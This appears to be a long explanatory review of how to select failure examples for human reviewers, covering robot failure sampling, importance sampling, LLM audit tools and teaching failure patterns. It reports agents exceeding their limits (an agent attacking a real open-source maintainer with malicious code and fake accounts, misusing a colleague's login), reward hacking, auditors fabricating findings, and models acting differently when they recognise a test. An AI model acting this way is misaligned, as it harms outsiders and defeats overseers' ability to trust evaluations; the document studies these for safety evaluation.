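Their method samples situations according to how likely they are given that the behavior occurred. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to how common the situation is multiplied by how likely it is to produce the behavior. If a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 100 and the car swerves half of the time, the product is 0.005. If a farm animal appears on one trip in 100,000 and the car always swerves, the product is 0.00001. A sample of swerves would contain about 500 pedestrians for every farm animal.

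When there are many possible situations, the program can't calculate all these products. Instead, it takes a random walk through the situations, trying a small change at each step. It accepts a change that raises the product and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, so over time it visits situations in proportion to their products.

The same group first used this approach on image classifiers in *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). One picture it found contained only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that the picture contained a sphere. Removing one small red cylinder reduced that confidence to 0.1%.

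RoCUS applies the method to robots and to any behavior that a program can measure, such as jerky movement or passing close to obstacles. Zhou and colleagues compare the method with running many random situations and keeping the few most extreme. That simpler approach misses the behavior if there are too few runs, and if there are too many, the chosen runs are all close to the single worst case, such as the farm animal. The random walk keeps showing different situations, and the user can set how extreme they are.

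The samples showed that a navigation policy trained on demonstrations mostly went around obstacles on the left, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to chance imbalances in its data or training. It also passed very close to the obstacles, because the demonstrations did. A robot arm that had to reach under either side of a T-shaped divider on a table often failed. When the researchers sampled its most successful attempts, all the targets were on the left. They made the arm keep further away from the divider, and it then performed much better on the right as well. These conclusions come from the researchers' own study of the samples, so they aren't evidence that a building manager would notice the same things.

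A sample like this shows which situations account for most of the swerving, but not how often the car swerves. The pictures could look the same whether it swerved on one trip in 100 or one in a million.

### Finding more than one kind of failure

A search that keeps improving its best result may explore little else. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that searches for individual failures tend to settle on one, such as the most severe, and leave other possibilities unexplored. If a reviewer watches ten clips from such a search, they might all show the same failure.

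More recently, researchers have tried to keep the failures varied. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their program could change 25 numbers describing a simulated scene, including the positions of objects, the lighting and the camera angle. It sorted scenes into a grid and rewarded the search for finding a high failure rate in a cell where it had previously found few failures.

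The models succeeded on 96% to 98% of the standard tasks, yet every search found hundreds of scenes in which they sometimes failed. For two of the models, a search that only maximized failures found about as many such scenes as the grid method, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. For the third and strongest model, the grid method also found more scenes. That model succeeded on 98.4% of attempts at the standard tasks and 38.0% of attempts in scenes from the grid search. The second figure is a poor guide to normal use because the search picked the scenes for their failures.

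The grid has two drawbacks for a reviewer. It groups scenes by the model's internal activity at the start of a run, so two scenes that look very different to a person could end up in the same cell. The clusters of critical states that Huang and colleagues used have the same problem. The search also scores any scene zero if the robot fails all four attempts, because Zhao and colleagues wanted some successful runs for training. A reviewer would need to see those scenes too, unless the task had become impossible.

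Driving researchers have also had trouble covering every kind of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared crashes from two methods with crashes from random simulation. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its search towards the worst results so far, missed two groups of crashes that were prominent in the random simulation. A diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, matched the random crashes better. But in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), an imbalance caused a diffusion model to overlook crashes with vehicles coming from some directions, so the researchers trained a separate model for each scenario.

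### Recovering a rate from a search

If a search makes failures 1,000 times more common and 20 of 200 runs fail, the policy does not fail 10% of the time. Each failure should count as only a thousandth of one:

estimated failure rate = (20 × 1/1,000) / 200 = 1 in 10,000

This correction is called importance sampling. In general, a run's weight is its natural probability divided by its probability under the search. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing runs' weights divided by the total number of runs. With 20 failures in 200 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5 in 10,000. Random testing would need about 200,000 runs to find 20 failures.

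Using their predictor this way, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for standing, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. They included less risky situations too, unlike when they were looking for a single failure. In theory, the best plan is to favor each situation in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. A starting position with a 1% chance of failure should come up ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one with a 0.01% chance.

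The calculation is simple only when the search makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor. Suppose 19 of the 20 failures have a weight of 1/1,000, but the last comes from a situation that the search made only twice as common, so its weight is 1/2. The estimate rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 385, and nearly all of it comes from that one run. If the search had not found that failure, the reviewer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

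*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates the problem in a test with three separate groups of failures, where a method that missed the third group gave a clearly biased estimate. One precaution is to give every situation some chance of appearing, as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does for a walking robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the search and using the random test's result if it finds at least several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing.

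Long episodes make the weights harder to control, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If a search makes each of 100 steps 10% more likely, the whole episode becomes almost 14,000 times as likely. This matters a great deal for language models, because they choose every word fragment with some probability. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of a language model to make a rare output more common, then weight each result by how much the alteration changed its probability. They tested this on two small models, with events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million on the smaller model, estimates from 128 outputs each were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average, in 95% of repeated trials. An estimate that rough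 can still distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

Researchers can estimate a failure rate from a search only if it records how likely it was to try each situation. Adaptive stress testing returns the best run it found, so researchers can't turn 18 collisions in 100 searches into a collision rate.

### Starting the policy in unfamiliar places

All these searches need a definition of failure. Frost and colleagues used a simpler method that puts an agent in places it would not normally reach and lets people watch. The method runs the agent, pauses it at a random moment, has a second policy steer it somewhere else, and then gives control back to the agent. The agent gets there by ordinary moves, so viewers see only situations that could arise. In the experiment, the second policy was a program that picked a reachable square at random and went to it.

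The agent moved through a gridworld with four connected rooms. Online workers watched ten clips of the agent and answered ten questions about its behavior when it started elsewhere. One group saw random clips, another saw clips with critical states, and the third saw clips that started from varied places. The first two groups never saw the agent in the room where the test began.

In the first task, viewers had to pick which of three videos showed the agent's real behavior in a new room, where it usually failed. One wrong video showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, different agents started in all four rooms, and viewers predicted whether they would reach the goal.

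| Clips shown | Real behavior picked (chance is 33%) | People | Success or failure predicted | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Varied starts | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

People who saw clips from varied starts did significantly better on the first task than the other groups, but only because those groups did so badly. Guessing without seeing any clips would have been right a third of the time. Viewers of the random clips and critical states did worse than that, so what they saw misled them. Frost and colleagues noticed that many workers seemed to assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The varied clips apparently corrected this assumption without teaching people what the agent would do instead.

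The groups did not differ significantly on the second task. Each of its two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time, which is better than any of the groups did.

The study had only 10 to 21 people per group and used a very simple world, so it is better evidence that familiar clips can mislead than that any particular remedy works. Varying where the robot starts also can't show everything that might change after deployment. If the new building has slippery floors throughout, clips from the old building will be misleading wherever the robot starts. Still, a manager could easily ask for clips from every room. For language-model agents, other models can steer them into unusual situations, as the next section describes.

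### What counterexamples and failed searches prove

A single counterexample proves that a failure can happen, at least in the simulator, however many other runs succeed. Before rejecting a policy because of it, a reviewer should check that the simulator is realistic and that a better policy could have avoided the failure. An extension of Lee and colleagues' method helps with the second check by running a new system and an older one in parallel and searching for cases where only the new one fails. If the older system kept two aircraft apart and the new one did not, the near collision was probably avoidable.

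The counterexample does not show how common the failure is. A clip of the robot falling in low sun looks the same whether this happens once in 1,000 runs or once in a million, and people may overreact to a vivid failure (discussed in the section on how selected examples mislead). The counterexample also does not show whether other failures remain. After engineers fix the camera, they have to search again, because the wet floor may now be the most likely cause of a fall.

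A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In 82 of their 100 encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Koren and Kochenderfer's results show that searches can miss failures, since the other methods found none for a car that could hit a pedestrian. Random testing gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but an adaptive search that finds nothing doesn't by itself.

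Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how much of the space of possible situations a search has covered. These measures work best when few things can vary. Zhao and colleagues changed 25 numbers, and trying every combination of just ten values for each would take 10^25 scenes.

A more practical measure is how often the search finds a failure when one exists. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot has a serious fault. If the search finds such faults 90% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. Developers can estimate the detection rate by running the search on policies with known faults, as long as those faults are about as hard to find as the ones they worry about.

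## Choosing which transcripts of language-model agents people read

A simulator can detect that a robot has fallen down the stairs, but someone has to read the transcript to find out that a language-model agent has misled its user or gone beyond its instructions. There are far too many transcripts for people to read. After a security incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behavior it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Testers therefore use language models both to search for failures and to do most of the reading, and people see only what these models pass on.

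### From a concern to a reading list

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, is a leading example. A person names a behavior of concern. A language model called the auditor then invents a scenario and simulates everything that the agent being tested, called the target, interacts with, including the user, the files and the results of tool calls. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript, and people can then read the highest-scoring transcripts. Each step may leave out something that could have changed a reviewer's verdict.

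In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) built a scenario to test whether a coding agent would use a colleague's login without permission. The agent has to submit some code, but the system rejects the agent's login, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file.

A judge that looks for one behavior can miss others. If it checks only whether the agent used the login, it will find no problem with an agent that ignores the login but overwrites the colleague's work. Lim and Neo added a second judge that scored how far the agent had exceeded its instructions in any way.

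The auditor chooses the details of each scenario. If it always puts the login in a file marked private, the transcripts won't show what the agent does with a login left in an ordinary settings file. Some scenarios never get built. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to test whether agents would follow harmful instructions, but a safety filter blocked many of its requests as possible cybersecurity risks. They had to leave that auditor out of their analysis of that behavior.

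The target then acts, usually for a limited time and in only a few attempts. Lim and Neo allowed at most three exchanges between auditor and target, so they could not have seen an agent use the login in a fourth. A few attempts, like any small random sample, are also likely to miss a rare behavior.

The judge may fail to score a transcript properly. Slater and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with a panel of three other models. They excluded two transcripts that were too long for one of the three. In another audit, the auditor wrote out its commands as plain text instead of running them, so the judges had nothing to assess. That transcript got the lowest possible score, the same score a transcript of perfect behavior would get.

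Finally, people read the list. Suppose the agent used the login in 20 of 1,000 transcripts. The judge flags 16 of these, and it also flags 5% of the other 980 by mistake, which adds 49. A person who reads all 65 flagged transcripts can throw out the 49 false alarms, but will never find the four cases the judge missed. To find those, someone would have to read transcripts that the judge did not flag. (The section on assembling a review set explains how to estimate a rate from both groups.)

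Transcripts can also be missing from the collection that the models search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access by mistake. The scan found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found more transcripts from tests with internet access that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident.

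Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but all four came from tests built by the same partner company, so it is weaker evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident.

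### How the auditor changes the findings

Slater and colleagues tested how much an audit depends on what is available to the auditor. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. One behavior they studied was reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. They ran about 20 audits for each combination, and judges scored the behavior from 1 to 10.

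Some auditors received a real codebase to draw on, and others received transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a related benchmark. With the codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one auditor-target pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs were already near the bottom of the scale. With the transcripts, scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

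With the same target and judges, a reviewer could therefore see an agent that hardly ever cheats or one that cheats often, depending on what someone gave the auditor. The transcripts may not have helped by revealing the target's weaknesses. When Slater and colleagues gave auditors only the summary of the benchmark paper, with no transcripts, most of the increase remained. The summary may have given the auditors better ideas for scenarios.

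The effect of the codebase is harder to interpret. In the two pairs where it reduced cheating, the judges also found the scenarios more realistic. The agents may have cheated mainly because the original scenarios were artificial. If so, the lower score is closer to how they behave in real work. Alternatively, the codebase may have limited the auditor to situations with little opportunity to cheat. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the study's other two behaviors, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wanted a bad code change.

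Auditors can also learn to produce findings that look worse than they are. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for transcripts that a judge found concerning, and it learned to manufacture alarming results. They then rewarded it for identifying a behavior they had planted in the target, and it learned to announce conclusions it had not established. As with the search in the previous section that found a visitor kicking the robot down the stairs, a high score did not mean a useful example.

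Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and chose the better one. They also had to include targets with nothing wrong with them so that the auditor learned not to raise false alarms. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms on normal targets. Anyone who buys or builds an auditor could also check what it reports about a model that behaves well.

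### Starting from real work

An auditor that invents everything often makes mistakes that reveal the test, such as files that don't fit together. Lim and Neo instead had the auditor continue real coding sessions. They took 100 sessions from a public collection, and a language model picked a natural stopping point in each. The auditor then wrote the user's next messages and the results of tool calls, steering the session towards a situation such as the rejected login. The judges read the real part for context but scored only what the agent did afterwards.

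The researchers measured realism by having a language model compare each transcript with real sessions they had set aside and pick the more realistic one in each pair.

| Type of transcript | How often the model picked it over another real session |
|---|---|
| Original real sessions | 43% |
| Real sessions continued by the auditor | 42% |
| Scenarios invented from scratch | 29% |

The first two figures come from only ten original sessions, but the continuations were clearly close to the sessions they came from. The agents also rarely wrote that they might be in a test. A scan found possible suspicion of a test in five of 900 continued sessions and one of 100 real ones.

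The 900 sessions covered three agents in three situations. Average scores for going beyond instructions were between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score. The situation affected the score more than the choice of agent did. The agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the agent. In one of the other situations, the tested behavior occurred in as many as 94 of 100.

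These percentages are rates for a situation the auditor arranged. If an agent's login fails while a colleague's valid login is available in only one of every 500 real sessions, an agent that misuses the colleague's login 6% of the time will do so about once in 8,300 sessions. The researchers had also selected the sessions to cover many projects and left out any with known misbehavior, so even the real parts were not a random sample of coding work. Comparing the agents is more informative. When a project's written rules forbade getting around a file's protection, Kimi K3 still did it in some sessions, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely.

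### How far to trust the judge

Researchers often check a judge by measuring whether several judges agree. In Slater and colleagues' study, agreement among the three model judges was moderate, between 0.63 and 0.75 for the three behaviors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between models can't show whether a person would have given the same scores, because the models could all overlook the same kind of deception.

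A judge is most likely to miss failures that look acceptable in the transcript. In one incident that Anthropic found, an agent attacked a real system while writing that its target was part of a simulation. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring model would probably not have flagged this transcript, because the agent's reasoning seemed to justify the attack. A reading list may therefore omit the most misleading transcripts, which a person would also find hard to judge.

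*Transect*, the UK AI Security Institute's software for condensing transcripts, uses a judge model to label each phase of a long run, such as debugging or writing, and a second model, the verifier, to check some of the labels. The verifier checks a label if the judge's confidence is below 0.6 or if repeated judgments agree less than 60% of the time. It also checks a random sample of about 5%, which can catch wrong labels that the judge gave with high confidence.

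The verifier is a weaker check than its name suggests, because by default it is the same model as the judge and sees the original label before giving its own. No person reviews the random 5% unless someone arranges it. The software also analyzes the first successful attempt unless the user chooses otherwise, so a reviewer interested in failures has to ask for them.

The developers tried it on an agent that had used 13 million tokens (word fragments) trying to write a machine-learning paper. The judge labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of them. Only two outputs received the label for forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed very few, or the judge may have missed some, because each output could have only one main label. The developers call a missing label weak evidence that the behavior was absent, and they link every label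 to its place in the transcript so that a reviewer can check it. The main agent had also delegated to other agents, which produced 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's messages would have missed most of the work.

Other tools let reviewers find transcripts to read by asking questions. Docent, made by the research organization Transluce, gives people a language-model assistant for exploring a collection of transcripts. This is more flexible than a fixed set of labels, but two reviewers who ask different questions may form different impressions of the same agent.

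*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) organizes a transcript around the agent's claims. If a coding agent reports that its change works, the reviewer can go from that statement to the test that supports it, then to the changed file and the original command. This can let a reviewer skip hundreds of unrelated steps. An ordinary program records the steps, but a language model links them to the claims they support, so a reviewer should check the original record before relying on a link. Starting from claims is also a poor way to find things the agent did not mention. If the agent used a colleague's login and left that out of its final report, no claim would link to it, although the reviewer might still find it by starting from the changed files.

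### From one alarming transcript to a rate

In July 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a transcript in which an agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The agent's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had given it internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards.

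The institute then reviewed all 122 runs from these tests, using automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unauthorized actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The transcript also left it unclear whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood the situation, because it had called the maintainer a "persona", meaning a simulated character. If it had misunderstood, clearer information might have stopped it.

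Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, answered this by replaying the incident and changing the information in the model's context. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their earlier messages with a summary, and the researchers started from a summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. Another model supplied the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

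The clarifications made no difference to the attacks. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, which rules out a true rate below about 89% at 95% confidence. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 replays (12%), though with so few replays the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the situation. Given about four or more clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test, but it attacked when they let it continue the task. A reviewer who had only questioned the model would have misjudged what it would do. Most of the other models showed the same gap between answers and actions to some degree, although for several it shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

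These replays began when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the code, and the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the replays don't show how often it attacks outsiders during cybersecurity tasks. To get a broader rate, the researchers had an auditor run 100 different simulated scenarios, each giving the agent an approved target and a summary of failed attempts to break into it. They counted how often the agent then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

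| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The incident was clearly part of a wider pattern, but the 60% rate does not apply to everyday use, because every scenario put the agent in a position where attacking an outsider might seem useful. The runs also provide less information than the same number of distinct scenarios would, because each scenario appears two to five times per model.

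The transcripts show why the models did not attack, which a reviewer could not learn from the table alone. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have zeros in the table, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as not being able to create an account, so it might attack if this were easier. Opus 4.8 also wrote about obstacles, and it ran out of room for text before finishing 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low.

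Searching the agents' reasoning for mentions of harm would have been a poor way to find the attacks. In the replays of the original incident, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in a test

Replaying a scenario 25 times works for behaviors that occur often. For behaviors too rare to appear in a test, Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, mentioned in the first section, extrapolates from the prompts that came closest to triggering them.

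1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model's answer will show the behavior. For one specific harmful sentence, the program can multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. For broader behaviors, it can draw many answers and count.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
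3. Take the highest-scoring prompts, and plot each score against the share of prompts that score at least as high, with the share on a logarithmic scale. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, implies that in many cases these points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

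In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and the score rises by 0.3 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| Share of prompts with at least this score | Score | Probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |

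Someone who read one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that the riskiest of a million prompts would trigger the behavior about once in every 15 attempts. The highest-scoring test prompts are also worth showing to a reviewer, because they suggest what kind of request triggers the behavior.

The forecast depends on the test prompts resembling real ones and on the line staying straight. The method is also much harder to use on agents. An agent that works for hours can reach the same bad outcome in many ways, so there is no single sentence whose probability a program can calculate. Measuring a probability of 0.01% by counting bad outcomes would take tens of thousands of runs of a single scenario.

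### When models recognize a test

Rates and forecasts from tests apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. During a test, an agent may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody will be hurt, which could make the measured rate of attacks too high. It may also hold back because it thinks someone is testing whether it behaves well, which could make the rate too low.

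Both happened often enough in the 100 scenarios to complicate the results. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. The newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that their behavior was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognizing the test.

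A reviewer can't settle this by checking whether the agent voices suspicion in the transcript. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the purpose was, it identified a test of its behavior 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, but the model evidently had enough clues to work it out. The low rates of suspicion in the sessions that Lim and Neo continued have the same limitation, because their scan detected only what the agents wrote.

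Anthropic also uses tools that interpret the model's internal activity to check whether it recognizes that it is being tested. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that awareness of a test influenced something the model chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the model's behavior changed as a result. Without such an estimate, reviewers don't know how much to discount a transcript in which the model behaves well.

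Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not try to sabotage safety research on their own initiative, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the test.

Bad behavior is harder to dismiss, even when an agent writes that nothing around it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also explained its behavior by saying nothing was real in July, when its target was a real person. Agents make such statements in ordinary work too, and OpenAI found them in 0.76% of its own staff's use of a model.

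## Teaching reviewers patterns of failure

A reviewer who watches the cleaning robot slip on a wet floor learns about that floor, but to supervise the robot they also need to know whether it will slip on damp carpet, or on a polished floor that only looks wet. Searches and transcript scans produce single cases, and the reviewer has to guess the rule that connects them. Several research groups have tried to find the rule first and then teach it. They worked mostly with image recognition and exam questions, where the system's answers are easy to check.

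### How people generalize without help

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured what people conclude about a language model from a single answer. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 test tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A small language model trained on the survey predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

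These revisions can mislead, because a model's abilities aren't correlated the way a person's are. People who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do a simple sum, but Llama-2 70B, an older model, solved the economics problem and got the sum wrong. It also solved a puzzle about players swapping positions on a soccer team, then failed one with almost identical wording.

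A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still do worse in use. Suppose two models can both do arithmetic, and one can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. People may see its advanced answers, assume it can do any mathematics, and give it basic calculus problems. They would give the weaker model only arithmetic, which it gets right.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by comparing the models' answers with the beliefs people would probably have formed. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. The second result is weak, since the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the trained predictor supplied the beliefs. The models are also long out of date, and people may have learned more about language models since.

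Other experiments suggest that people form one overall opinion of a system and apply it to every task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a scripted AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

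It is less clear whether people react more strongly to surprising failures. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of accuracy more than errors on hard ones. But Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no significant difference when 577 people bid to use a tool that draws diagrams, with 50 cents earned for a successful diagram. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for errors on complex ones (p = 0.161). Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error in ten examples to 24 after three and 21 after five.

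Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can recognize it. People trust a calculator's arithmetic, for example, without expecting it to hold a conversation. In their experiment, both error patterns depended on how complex the diagram was, so they were about equally easy to notice. They propose varying how easy the pattern is to learn, which would test the main assumption behind teaching people about failures.

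### From a group of failures to a lesson

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the whole process, from collecting errors to teaching people about them. In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help.

1. **Group the cases.** A program represents each photograph as a point, so that similar photographs lie close together. It looks for regions where people would do better if they changed how they used the AI, either by trusting it more or by ignoring it.
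2. **Describe each group.** A language model reads captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description that separates them.
3. **Correct the description.** The program finds the outside photograph that fits the description best and the inside photograph that fits it worst. The language model sees both and rewrites the description.
4. **Teach and test.** The learner tries a photograph from the region and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the success rates of people and the AI in that region, and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

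The third step matters because a description can fit every example in a group and still be too broad. One region contained empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of traffic, because captions rarely mention what is absent. The program then found a busy city street at night that fitted the description too well, and the next versions specified a road without congestion.

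People can also write the descriptions themselves, but often get them wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs in which an image-recognition model had often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a train. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought caused the errors. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

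| How the group was chosen | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, an automatic grouping method | 49% |
| Domino, another automatic grouping method | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The percentages cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough matching photographs.

A description that fitted more of the photographs in its group was no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two automatic methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors and so pick an unrepresentative sample of each kind of photograph. For example, a model might miss 25% of all giraffes but only 15% of giraffes standing behind trees (30 of 200). If a method showed 18 of those 30 misses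 and two successes, almost anyone would conclude that trees were the problem, even though the model does better than usual on giraffes behind trees.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and for the groups that the automatic methods found, all three descriptions matched only 25% of the time and all three differed 30% of the time. Johnson and colleagues recommend looking for examples that contradict a description before acting on it. Someone preparing a lesson could do this by drawing a fresh random sample of cases that fit the description and counting the failures.

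### Which patterns are worth teaching

A correct description may still be useless to a reviewer, because it applies too rarely or to too many successful cases. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures for choosing patterns:

coverage = failures in the group / all failures

error ratio = failures in the group / successes in the group

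In this invented example, the cleaning robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. A supervisor learns one pattern and takes control whenever it applies.

| Pattern | Failures | Successes | Coverage | Error ratio | Failures not prevented | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with furniture | 90 | 810 | 90% | 0.11 | 10 | 810 |
| Glass door at sunset | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4.0 | 96 | 1 |
| Wet floor | 40 | 20 | 40% | 2.0 | 60 | 20 |

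The furniture pattern covers most failures only because it covers most runs, and its error ratio is the same as the robot's overall ratio of 100 to 900. The glass-door pattern is reliable, but a supervisor who learns only that one will still see 96 failures. The wet-floor pattern is the most useful because its coverage of failures and its error ratio are both fairly high.

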